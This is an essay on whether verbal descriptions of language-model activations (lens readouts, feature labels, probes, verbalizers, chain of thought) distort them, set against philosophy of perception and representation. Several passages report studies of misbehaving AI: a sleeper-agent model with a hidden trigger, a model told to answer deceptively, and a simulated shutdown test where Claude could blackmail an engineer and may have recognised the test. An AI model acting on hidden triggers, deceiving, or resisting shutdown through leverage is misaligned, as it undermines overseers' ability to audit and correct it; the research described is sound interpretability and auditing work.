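# Whether natural-language descriptions distort the internal states of neural networks

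## Activations and the methods that put them into words

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in dozens of steps and then predicts the text that comes next. Nobody wrote the intermediate steps by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

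Interpretability research tries to find out what happens between a network's input and its output. A growing share of its results is written in ordinary English, such as "this neuron responds to the names of capital cities" or "this internal state contains a plan to end the line with 'rabbit'". These descriptions are meant to be easy to read, but they may not fit the numbers they describe. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about human perception, namely whether a person can see more than she has concepts for.

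### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that English tokens average about four characters. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence.

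A stack of layers refines these vectors, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can carry information about "class" to the vector at "it". The other part, a small feed-forward network that engineers call the MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. For one position, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

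$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP at layer $i$, and $r^{(i)}$ is the running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

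An *activation* is the vector that a neural network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each token and about a hundred million for a page of 3,000 characters.

Activations contain many numbers, but a bigger obstacle to interpreting them is that no operation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, and the model would compute the same thing. So it is pointless to ask what coordinate 1,207 stands for. Any meaning must lie in directions or more complicated shapes, which researchers have to find.

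### One prompt, layer by layer

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) traces the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The correct continuation is "Austin", and the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. The activations from the run form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. There are a few hundred activations in all, each made up of 2,560 numbers.

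Researchers first examine a cell with a *lens*. The simplest, the logit lens, converts an intermediate activation into word scores the way the model converts its final activation, then lists the highest-scoring words. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the intermediate activation by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final activation, averaged over many texts. With the Jacobian lens, "Dallas" is the top word at most layers of the "Dallas" column, but "Texas" ranks high from layer 6 and first from layer 28. In the last column, above "is", the lens gives "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin".

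The activation at "Dallas", layer 15, could be described as representing "Dallas", "Texas", "a city in Texas", "a place whose state is about to matter", or "a proper noun in a trivia question". The lens can't show which description is right, because it only ranks single tokens, and many concepts don't fit into one token. Barez and colleagues point out that "photoperiodism" may show up in a lens as "photo", which could belong to many words.

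### Four routes into words

One way to say more is to take the network apart and name the pieces. The obvious pieces are *neurons*, the individual units inside an MLP, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 per layer. Neurons, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, do have an identity of their own, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The trouble is that many respond to several things that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on the activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. Training minimises

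$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad rebuild and the second penalises heavy use of the entries. Each learned direction is a candidate *feature*: a direction or region in activation space that tracks some property of the input or output.

To name a neuron or feature, researchers give a second language model the snippets of text on which the neuron or feature is most active and ask for a phrase that describes what the snippets share. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples, and they warn that such phrases are often too broad. *ADAG* (2026) labels groups of components automatically, and its labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Dallas question include "Dallas Texas" and "not[two-word city capitals]". It is easy to see how a network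 might use the first, but much less clear that anything in the network draws the distinction in the second. People also disagree about which components to name. Without using an SAE, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in the same model that carry out single steps of the task, such as getting from a city to its state.

A *probe* starts from a word that the researcher has already chosen. Say the word is "Texas". The researcher collects activations from many prompts, marks each as involving Texas or not, and trains a simple classifier on them, usually a linear one:

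$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training determines $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. If the probe does well on activations outside its training set, those activations contain information about Texas or something correlated with it. A flexible enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself, so careful researchers also train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

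Probes take little compute and can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The experimenters took the difference between the average activations for a "yes" and a "no" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?". That direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99% (50% would be chance and 100% perfect separation). This doesn't show that the direction is the model's representation of danger, because, by the experimenters' own explanation, the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The experimenters also supplied the word "dangerous" themselves, since a probe returns only a number and can't reveal anything that nobody thought to ask about.

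A *verbalizer* removes that restriction. It is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes free text about it. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, does this without any training. It runs a model on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the activation of interest. The model tends to continue the copying pattern, so its output serves as a readout of that activation. The transplanted activation may be unlike anything the model normally has at that position, which can garble the result, so later methods train the verbalizer. LatentQA runs the target model on an instruction (to evoke "triumphant hubris", for instance), saves the activation, and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about it, using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

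*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs the verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, a model that has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The verbalizer writes whole paragraphs. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA text for the line break that followed repeatedly mentioned rabbits, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

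The last method, reading the model's *chain of thought*, needs no access to its internals. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer and then conditions on, and people commonly read it as an account of how the model reached that answer. The text is the studied model's own output and does not describe any particular activation. Because the model takes each written token back in as input, the text can be part of the computation as well as a commentary on it. It need not be all of the computation, since Zahedi and colleagues found that for 89–92% of simple retrieval questions, the right answer already ranked first somewhere in Gemma's residual stream before the model had written any reasoning.

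### What a state encodes and what the network does with it

"This activation encodes Texas" and "the network uses Texas to arrive at Austin" are different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The claim about encoding concerns what somebody could recover from the activation. The claim about use concerns causes, and to test it one has to change the activation and see what happens. The standard tool is *steering*, which means adding a vector $v$ to an activation at some strength $\alpha$:

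$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the difference between two mean activations. For example, researchers have subtracted the mean activation on requests that a model fulfils from the mean on requests that it refuses. Adding the result to the model's activations can make it refuse more. If changing an activation's component along a direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the network uses that component.

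Zahedi and colleagues used a variant that swaps one word for another. Let $u$ be the lens's direction for the old word and $w$ its direction for the new one, both of length 1, and let $c = u^\top h$ measure how much of the old word the activation holds. The edit takes that amount out and puts in $s$ times as much of the new word:

$$\tilde{h} = h - c\,u + s\,|c|\,w$$

Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the "Dallas" token in layer 21 changed the model's answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Over a larger set of such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. So the network uses "Texas" at the "Dallas" token. The lens also shows "Texas" at the answer position, but the network doesn't use it there. Someone who read only the decoded words would describe both positions the same way.

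On simpler prompts that ask for a country's capital, edits to the country's token stop working from about layer 22, because the later tokens already carry the answer by then. It is natural to guess that the Dallas prompt behaves the same way. If so, "Texas" becomes the top word at "Dallas" about six layers after it stops affecting the answer there.

The network also used information that the lens could not display when prompts asked for an antonym. Copying in the entire activation of a different word changed the answer to that word's antonym for 80% of items, but swapping along the lens's directions almost never did.

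Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the features a probe relies on match the features that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and broke a probe for truth down into SAE features. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that only the probe weights flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the order of the results held, but the gap was much smaller, with 12% flipped for overlap features and 8.5% for probe-only features.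 These results come from one probe on one model.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model had picked the wrong answer, and a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a high probe score is limited even as evidence about encoding, because it shows that information is available but not how much that information shapes the representation.

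Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. Erasing information about grammatical number makes models worse at matching verbs to subjects, which Millière and Buckner rightly count as strong evidence that the models use it. But if performance had stayed the same, that would not have shown that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A sentence describing an activation of 4,096 numbers may distort it in three ways. It may leave out much of what the activation encodes, add things the activation doesn't encode, or divide the activation into separate items, such as a city and a state, that don't correspond to separate parts of the network's workings. Even a sentence that correctly describes what the activation encodes can mislead a reader who takes it as an account of what the network does.

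People who audit models need to know whether these descriptions are accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated test in which Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and has material it could use to blackmail him. In runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer, and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, the autoencoder's description of its activations still contained lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that line is accurate, the good behaviour is weak evidence of what Claude would do in a real situation. If the verbalizer made it up, auditors who believe it may discard a valid result. They can't check which is true because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the model's underlying beliefs directly. The verbalizer is also known to invent phrases that weren't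 in the text the model was processing.

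## What it means for a description to distort

Imagine a tiny network that controls a heater. One of its activations holds only an estimate of the room's temperature, and the heater's output falls smoothly as the estimate rises. The estimate is currently 17.3 °C. Real activations are far more complicated, but this example is enough to show all three ways a description can distort an activation.

Suppose a network's activation encodes an estimate that a room is 17.3 °C. "The network estimates that the room is between 10 and 20 °C" is true but much less exact than the activation. This is *omission*, because the description leaves out content that the state has. "The network estimates 17.3 °C and predicts rain" is *addition*, because the description includes content that the state lacks. *Imposed structure* is harder to spot. It occurs when a description divides the state into parts or categories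 that play no role in how the network works. For example, "The network estimates 17.3 °C, which is 1.3 degrees into its 'cool' band" gives the exact estimate and makes no false claim about the room, but the network has no bands, and nothing in it changes at 16 °C.

Each sentence contains only one of the errors, so the errors can occur separately. Addition and imposed structure lead to different wrong predictions, although imposed structure could be called a special case of addition, since the claim about a band is false. Someone who believes in the rain forecast will expect the network to act on it, while someone who believes in the band will expect the heater's output to jump at 16 °C.

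A description of an activation can be accurate even if the network's estimate of the room's temperature is wrong. If the room is at 25 °C, "the network estimates 17.3 °C" is still an accurate description of the activation.

### The argument from structure

The suspicion that words always distort activations can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Activations do not divide into discrete, word-like concepts.
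2. Words can only present a state as if it did divide that way.
3. A description whose structure differs from the structure of its object misrepresents that object.

Therefore, verbal descriptions distort activations.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise depends on measurements of networks and the second on what language can do. The third is a general claim about representation, so one can test it on maps and thermometers.

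There is a respectable case for it. Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, defined an accurate representation as one that matches its object part for part and relation for relation. Suppose $f$ pairs each part of the object with exactly one part of the representation, and each relation $R$ among the object's parts with exactly one relation $R'$ in the representation. The representation is accurate if

$$R(a,b) \iff R'(f(a), f(b))$$

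A good map fits this definition because "west of" on the ground corresponds to "left of" on the paper. In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins defends a related claim about science, that a representation can be correct only if it preserves some of the object's structure.

Neither Ghins nor Russell establishes premise 3. Ghins accepts a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves relations but may send several things to one, so a representation can have less structure than its object and still be correct. Russell's definition is stricter, but he treats it as an ideal limit. He calls a small-scale map vague because it leaves out the bends in a road and so fits many slightly different roads. He adds that vague knowledge need not be false. "He is tall" is more likely to be true than "he is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in", because more facts would make it true.

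Taken literally, premise 3 also proves too much. Russell points out that the word "precedes" means a relation but is itself only another word in the sentence. A sentence about a river is a string of separate words, unlike the river. If that difference were enough for misrepresentation, nearly every sentence would misrepresent its subject, and descriptions of activations would be no more distorted than descriptions of rivers.

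A defender could weaken premise 3 to say that a description misrepresents its object when it attributes to the object a structure that the object lacks. This version is hard to deny, and it covers the heater's imaginary band. But the defender would then have to strengthen premise 2 from the claim that words are discrete to the claim that words attribute discreteness to whatever people use them to describe, and they don't. The English sentence "The heater's output falls smoothly as the estimate rises" describes something continuous, and researchers can write that a model's states for the days of the week lie on a circle. The original argument is persuasive only if one overlooks that premise 2 is obvious on one reading and premise 3 on another.

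### Temperatures and numbers

Measurement shows how a description can differ in structure from its object without doing any harm. Numbers have many properties that temperatures lack. The number 20 is even, and it is twice 10, but a room at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a room at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio has gone. What does survive the change of scale is the ratio between two differences. Since $F = 1.8\,C + 32$,

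$$\frac{F_1 - F_2}{F_3 - F_4} = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{C_3 - C_4}$$

"The room warmed twice as much in the afternoon as in the morning" is equally true in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but "twice as hot" depends on the scale. People don't generally conclude from this that thermometers distort temperature, because they learn which comparisons depend on the scale and disregard them.

Some philosophers think that talk about minds works the same way. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compared "believes that *p*" with "has a mass of *n* kilograms". The first phrase takes a proposition and the second a number, and people use relations among propositions to reason about minds as they use relations among numbers to reason about physical objects. For example, they infer that a force $f$ on a mass $m$ gives an acceleration of $f/m$, and that someone who fears that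 *p* wants *p* not to be the case. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, describes the resulting view, on which ascribing a belief to a person specifies her state by its location in a measurement space, as a reading specifies a temperature by its place on a scale. Matthews (2007), in *The measure of mind*, developed the idea at book length, against the more common view that to believe something is to have a sentence-like representation of it in one's head.

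*Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), by Chris Swoyer, explains why such stand-ins are useful. People can draw conclusions about an object by reasoning about a representation that shares some of its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* requires any acceptable theory of scientific representation to account for this kind of reasoning, and gives the example of a doctor who learns about bones from an X-ray. The shared structure can be partial, as the doctor can learn from a flat image without inferring that bones are flat.

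If this is right, a difference in structure misleads only when a reader mistakes a property of the notation for a property of the thing described. Russell called this the "fallacy of verbalism". He had in mind people who infer from the vagueness of words that the world is vague, and who suggest that more precise language is less suited to describing its primitive chaos.

Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, applies the lesson to a patient called DF, who can put a card into a slot although she can't report which way the slot is turned. She knows how to post the card, and on one leading analysis, saying so ascribes knowledge of a proposition to her. Glauer argues that this doesn't tell us whether her brain contains anything structured like a proposition. By the same reasoning, "this activation represents that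 Dallas is in Texas" could be true of a network with no separate parts for "Dallas", "is in" and "Texas". A reader would be wrong to infer from the three phrases that the network must have three parts that an engineer could delete independently.

The analogy doesn't show that verbal descriptions of activations are accurate. Churchland thought that everyday talk of beliefs and desires had the form of a measurement system but was probably a false theory. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or learning. Numbers can measure temperature because temperatures have an order and differences that can be compared. The numbers on football shirts can also be ordered and subtracted, but the results don't correspond to anything about the players. Physicists know which conclusions about temperature they can safely draw from the numbers, while researchers are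 still finding out through experiments which conclusions about activations they can safely draw from sentences.

### Vehicle and content

A representation has a *vehicle*, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and a *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content might be Texas. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces a good deal of confusion in interpretability to the word "feature", which researchers use for both. For example, a "feature" can be a dog's snout in a picture or the detector for snouts inside the network.

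Most verbal descriptions of activations are about content. When an NLA's text for a line break mentions a rabbit, the claim is that the activation carries information about a rabbit or the word "rabbit". Premise 1 is about vehicles, meaning how activations are put together. A map and a paragraph can both carry the information that Dallas is in Texas, even though the ink on the map doesn't divide into words. So even if premise 1 is true, it doesn't follow that a sentence gets an activation's content wrong.

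The content of an internal state might fit words badly. It could be finer than any vocabulary, or it could group things in ways that no human does. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the second possibility seriously in *The Vector Grounding Problem* because language models have such an unusual training history and criteria of success. In either case, a sentence fails by leaving out part of the content or replacing it with something else. Anyone who claims this has to show it for the state in question, because a general premise about structure can't establish it.

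Other descriptions are about vehicles. "Layer 15 has one direction for the city and another for the state" is a claim about how the network is put together, and here a wrong division does make the description wrong. But it is hard to decide which divisions are wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Sparse autoencoders, for example, yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling any one of these the correct level. They suggest judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

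That standard still rules out some descriptions. The heater's "cool" band fails it because the predicted jump at 16 °C doesn't occur, and we can see that without knowing the one correct way to divide up the network.

### What gives a state its content

A description can be wrong about a state's content only if the state has content, and philosophers disagree about where content comes from. For example, a direction in a language model might be active when the text mentions Texas and, less often, when it mentions cowboy boots. If a researcher labels the direction "Texas", the label's accuracy can depend on which account of content is right.

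On a simple *causal* account, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The direction would then represent something like "Texas or cowboy boots", so the label would omit part of its content.

On *teleological* accounts, what a state represents depends on its function. If training preserved the direction because information about Texas improved the model's predictions, then the direction represents Texas, the label is correct, and the direction's response to boots is an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière combine the two ideas, requiring that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and that evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information. They think further training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, since it preserves states that help the model give true answers. More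 tentatively, they suggest that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game encode the positions of the pieces in ways that affect their output.

On a *structural* account, a network's states get their content from a pattern of relations they share with something outside the network. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a 2021 experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Williams cautions that such matches are easy to find, because with enough freedom in the pairing almost anything corresponds to almost anything else. A match could also be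 a by-product of a match with some third thing. So for the states to have content, the network must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Testing the "Texas" label on this account would involve checking how the direction relates to the directions for other states and places, and whether the model uses those relations.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from the network's computation instead. Suppose a simple causal model describes how a network decides whether two faces have the same expression, and one variable stands for "same expression". Any part of the network that plays this variable's causal role inherits its content. The proposal fits how researchers test their labels, by intervening, but it assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have contents.

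In practice, the accounts overlap a good deal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could also misrepresent the property. A probe can check the first criterion. Checking the second requires an intervention, and checking the third requires some standard for telling an error from a correct response to something else, as with the boots.

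Some people deny that language models represent anything beyond text. Williams reports a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without ever having seen the things they mention, such as coconuts. If language models are like the octopus, a state could at most represent the word "Texas", and a description that mentions the place would add content. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, goes further and holds that all meaning in these systems comes from the humans who build and interpret them. If so, a description can't omit or add to a state's content, because the state has none, but it could still impose a structure that the network doesn't have. Stegemann is attacking a stronger claim than Coelho Mollo and Millière make, since they think a state can have content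 even in a system that understands nothing.

### Counting bits

Omission looks unavoidable if one simply compares sizes. At 16 bits each, the 4,096 numbers of a Llama-3.1-8B activation make

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

A description of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most

$$500 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 500 \times 16.97 \approx 8{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

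In practice, a 500-token description carries far fewer bits than its theoretical maximum, because most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish. The activation can hold almost eight times that maximum, so a description would need nearly 3,900 tokens, or about five pages, to match it. The 4,096 numbers have far more possible settings than there are 500-token texts, so no method could give each setting its own.

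But most of those settings never occur. At a given layer, the activation at the 500th token of a text depends only on the model's weights and on those 500 tokens. If the weights are fixed, there can't be more possible activations at that point than there are 500-token sequences, so about 8,500 bits are enough to identify one. A 500-token description can therefore identify the activation exactly by copying out the prompt. That description would be useless, because it would contain what the model read but not what the model computed from it. Still, it shows that a description doesn't have to leave anything out just because it is smaller than the activation. Longer prompts can produce more activations than there are 500-token texts, in which case some activations may have to share a description.

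Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make a more abstract version of the argument. They count any set of possible states as a property. A memory of three bits has 8 states and so $2^8 = 256$ properties, including "is 001, 100 or 111". By Cantor's theorem, a network with infinitely many possible states would have more properties than there are finite descriptions. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many properties. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a list could then specify any property, though it might be hopelessly long. They also accept that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions of activation space that the network never uses. The same argument applies to an idealised ruler, which has more sets of lengths than anyone could describe, but this doesn't make "30 centimetres" a bad measurement.

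Too few bits can make a description vague but not false. Allowing a longer description doesn't prevent the other two errors, because even a 4,000-token description can be made up.

Showing that a description omits something important requires two activations that fit it equally well but have different effects. Russell gave the example of two glasses of water that look the same, though one is full of typhoid bacilli. The two "Texas" readings in the Dallas prompt are such a pair, because the network uses only the one at the "Dallas" token. The description leaves out whether the network uses the reading, which could be added in one more token.

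## The dispute over non-conceptual content in perception

The second premise of the argument from structure is that words can only present a state as if it divided into discrete concepts. Philosophers of perception have debated a closely related claim since Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). *Conceptualists* hold that the content of a person's experience consists entirely of concepts she has, and *non-conceptualists* deny this.

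The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) says that a state has *non-conceptual content* if it represents the world in a way that doesn't require its bearer to have the concepts needed to specify that content. Somebody else may have those concepts. For example, linguists describe the grammar in a speaker's head using terms that most speakers have never learned, and vision scientists describe early visual processing in terms of "zero-crossings", a concept that few sighted people have. So the definition doesn't imply that non-conceptual content can't be put into words, or that doing so must distort it, and either claim needs a further argument.

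### More shades than concepts

The best-known argument for non-conceptual content starts from colour. Evans asked whether people really have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart, and he clearly expected the answer "no". Spelled out, the *fineness-of-grain argument* goes like this:

1. A person can tell apart more shades than she has colour concepts for.
2. If she can tell two shades apart by looking, her experiences of them differ in content.
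3. If the content of her experience consisted entirely of concepts she has, any difference in content would require a difference in those concepts.

Therefore, the content of her experience does not consist entirely of concepts she has.

A paint manufacturer might call two nearly identical shades red 27 and red 29. Most people can see that the shades differ when they are side by side, but have only the concept "red" for both.

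Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, extends the argument to shapes, textures and sounds. He adds that it isn't enough to list which properties a person perceives, because she can perceive the same property in different ways. Someone can see the same figure as a square or as a diamond. A listener can hear middle C and the F-sharp above it, played together on a piano, as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even if she knows no music theory.

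Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* emphasises how specific each perceived shade is more than how many shades there are. The concept "blue" covers many shades, but a blue thing always looks some exact shade. Heck even suspects that, strictly speaking, nothing ever looks *blue*. The sky and the sea each look a particular colour, and the two experiences may have no element in common that corresponds to the word. The similarity would then arise only later, when the person classifies what she sees. Heck treats this as a suspicion about how vision works, which evidence could overturn.

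### "That shade"

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) by rejecting premise 1. He thinks it looks true only if one counts just the concepts that have names. Someone who lacks a name for red 27 can still look at the chip and think "that shade", and this *demonstrative concept* is exactly as fine-grained as her experience. McDowell wanted this result because he holds that experiences give people reasons for their beliefs, and that only something with conceptual content can be a reason.

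But not everything a person says while pointing expresses a concept. Wittgenstein imagined a man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. To rule out such cases, McDowell requires that the person be able to recognise the shade again, if only for a short time, after the sample is gone.

In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, Kelly (2001) argues that this requirement makes the reply fail. He imagines someone who looks at two similar green chips side by side and reliably says that they differ. The experimenter then shows her one of the chips ten times and asks each time whether it is the one that was on the left. She says "yes" five times and "no" five times. By McDowell's standard she has no concept of that shade, even though she saw how it differed from the other. Kelly thinks such cases are common.

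Kelly's argument requires only that such a person be possible. Peacocke builds on Diana Raffman's empirical point that people can discriminate far more perceptible properties than they can remember and identify. He adds that McDowell's view would fail even if people had better memories, because somebody seeing a shade for the first time can't recognise it, yet it already looks a specific way to them.

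Kelly considers several replies McDowell could make and admits that one worries him. The person who compares the greens may have a single experience of the difference between them, rather than two experiences with different contents. This is a serious possibility, since a visual system could detect an edge between two patches without registering the exact shade of either. If she does have a single experience, premise 2 fails, and the number of differences people can detect is a poor guide to how finely their experience represents each colour on its own.

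A conceptualist could also drop the recognition requirement. Peacocke accepts that some demonstrative concepts last only as long as the experience does, but he sees a deeper problem than memory, which is that "that shade" gets its precision from the experience. The way the chip looks helps to determine which shade the person is thinking of, so the concept can't explain what it is for the chip to look that way. Bill Brewer, who defended a view like McDowell's and later proposed revising it, answers that having the experience just is entertaining a content that includes the demonstrative concept. It is hard to see what evidence would settle this.

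The phrase "that shade" gets its precision from the sample it refers to, so it describes a color precisely only to someone who can see the sample. A painter who read "Paint the wall that shade" in a letter, without the paint chip, would not know which color to use.

### Eleven names for a circle

The three ways of making a description more exact, which are more words, degree terms and pointing, do different amounts of good. Suppose that a state represents only a hue, and that hues form a circle from 0 to 360 degrees. (Real colours also vary in lightness and saturation.) A describer has 11 colour words that cover equal ranges, unlike real ones. If a reader who hears a word always guesses the middle of its range, the width $w$ of each range and the mean error $\bar{e}$ for $n$ words are

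$$w = \frac{360}{n}, \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{w}{4} = \frac{90}{n}$$

With 11 words, each range is about 33 degrees wide, so the reader is off by about 8 degrees on average and 16 at worst. Degree terms help by splitting every range into three. A green, for example, can be "slightly yellowish", "slightly bluish" or plain. Giving the hue as a whole number of degrees helps much more.

| Number of names | Width of each range | Mean error | Chance that two hues 1° apart have different names |
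|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32.7° | 8.2° | 3% |
| 33 | 10.9° | 2.7° | 9% |
| 360 | 1° | 0.25° | 100% |

Pointing at a sample removes the error completely, as long as the reader can see the sample.

So the describer can make the omission as small as they like, but borders between the names remain. With 11 words, two hues 32 degrees apart can have the same name, while two hues less than a degree apart have different names if a border falls between them. A reader who thinks the names stand for separate states will expect something to change at the border, like the person who believed in the heater's "cool" band. Using more names makes the jump at each border smaller but adds more borders.

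What removes this mistake is a sentence about how the hues are arranged, such as "hue varies smoothly around a circle". The distance between hues $a$ and $b$ is then the shorter way round:

$$d(a,b) = \min\big(|a-b|,\; 360-|a-b|\big)$$

By this rule, 359° and 1° are 2 degrees apart, even though the numerals look very different. A whole sentence can describe something continuous, as in the heater example, so premise 2 is much more plausible for single labels than for sentences. A label such as "green" is too short to specify which colors are next to green or how gradually green changes into them. The short phrases that researchers attach to neurons and features have the same limitation.

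Vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it looks even when a state represents many quantities at once. With ten independent circles and 11 ranges on each, there are

$$11^{10} \approx 26 \text{ billion}$$

combinations. Nobody could learn a separate word for each of them, but a list of ten words from a vocabulary of 110 picks out any one. The difficulty is that somebody first has to find out which ten quantities the state represents.

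### Losing information on purpose

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, argues that the step from seeing to believing has to lose information, because that is how classification works. He gives "digital" and "analog" his own meanings. A signal that carries the information that a thing has some property does so in *digital* form if it carries nothing more specific about that thing, and in *analog* form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" is digital, since it leaves open how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. A photograph is analog, since it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much, along with the cup's shape and colour.

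Dretske's distinction between "analog" and "digital" is about specificity, whereas engineers usually use the words for what is continuous and what comes in steps. A photograph made of pixels therefore still shows the coffee in analog form in his sense. Dretske thinks language could in principle express analog content, but a sentence that expressed everything in a photograph would have to be "enormously complex".

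His main example is a speedometer wired to a device that tells a novice driver when to change gear. The needle can show any whole speed from 0 to 99 mph. The device plays one tone for 0–14, a second for 15–24, a third for 25–49 and a fourth for 50–99. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the needle carries

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

and the third tone, which narrows 100 possibilities to 25, carries 2 bits. Averaged over all speeds, the tones carry about 1.7 bits. In exchange for the lost 4.9 bits, the system treats 32 and 43 mph as the same kind of thing, which is what the driver needs. A program that recognises the letter A in any typeface likewise has to ignore what makes each printed A different.

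The borders between the tones are real features of this machine, although nothing special happens to the needle at 25 mph. "The car is in the third-gear range" could fairly describe the state that drives the tones. It is also true of the needle, but vague, and it becomes misleading if it suggests that the needle's positions come in four groups. So whether a description imposes structure can depend on which part of a system it describes. A network might have smooth representations in one layer and sharp categories in a later one, and the same words would then fit one layer better than the other.

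Dretske also gives evidence that people take in more than they can report. In an experiment by George Sperling, people saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four. But which ones they named depended on a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone, so information about the other letters must still have been available then. A short report is thus weak evidence that there was little to report, and the same caution should apply to a verbalizer's paragraph about an activation. Asking several different questions about one saved activation would be roughly like moving Sperling's marker.

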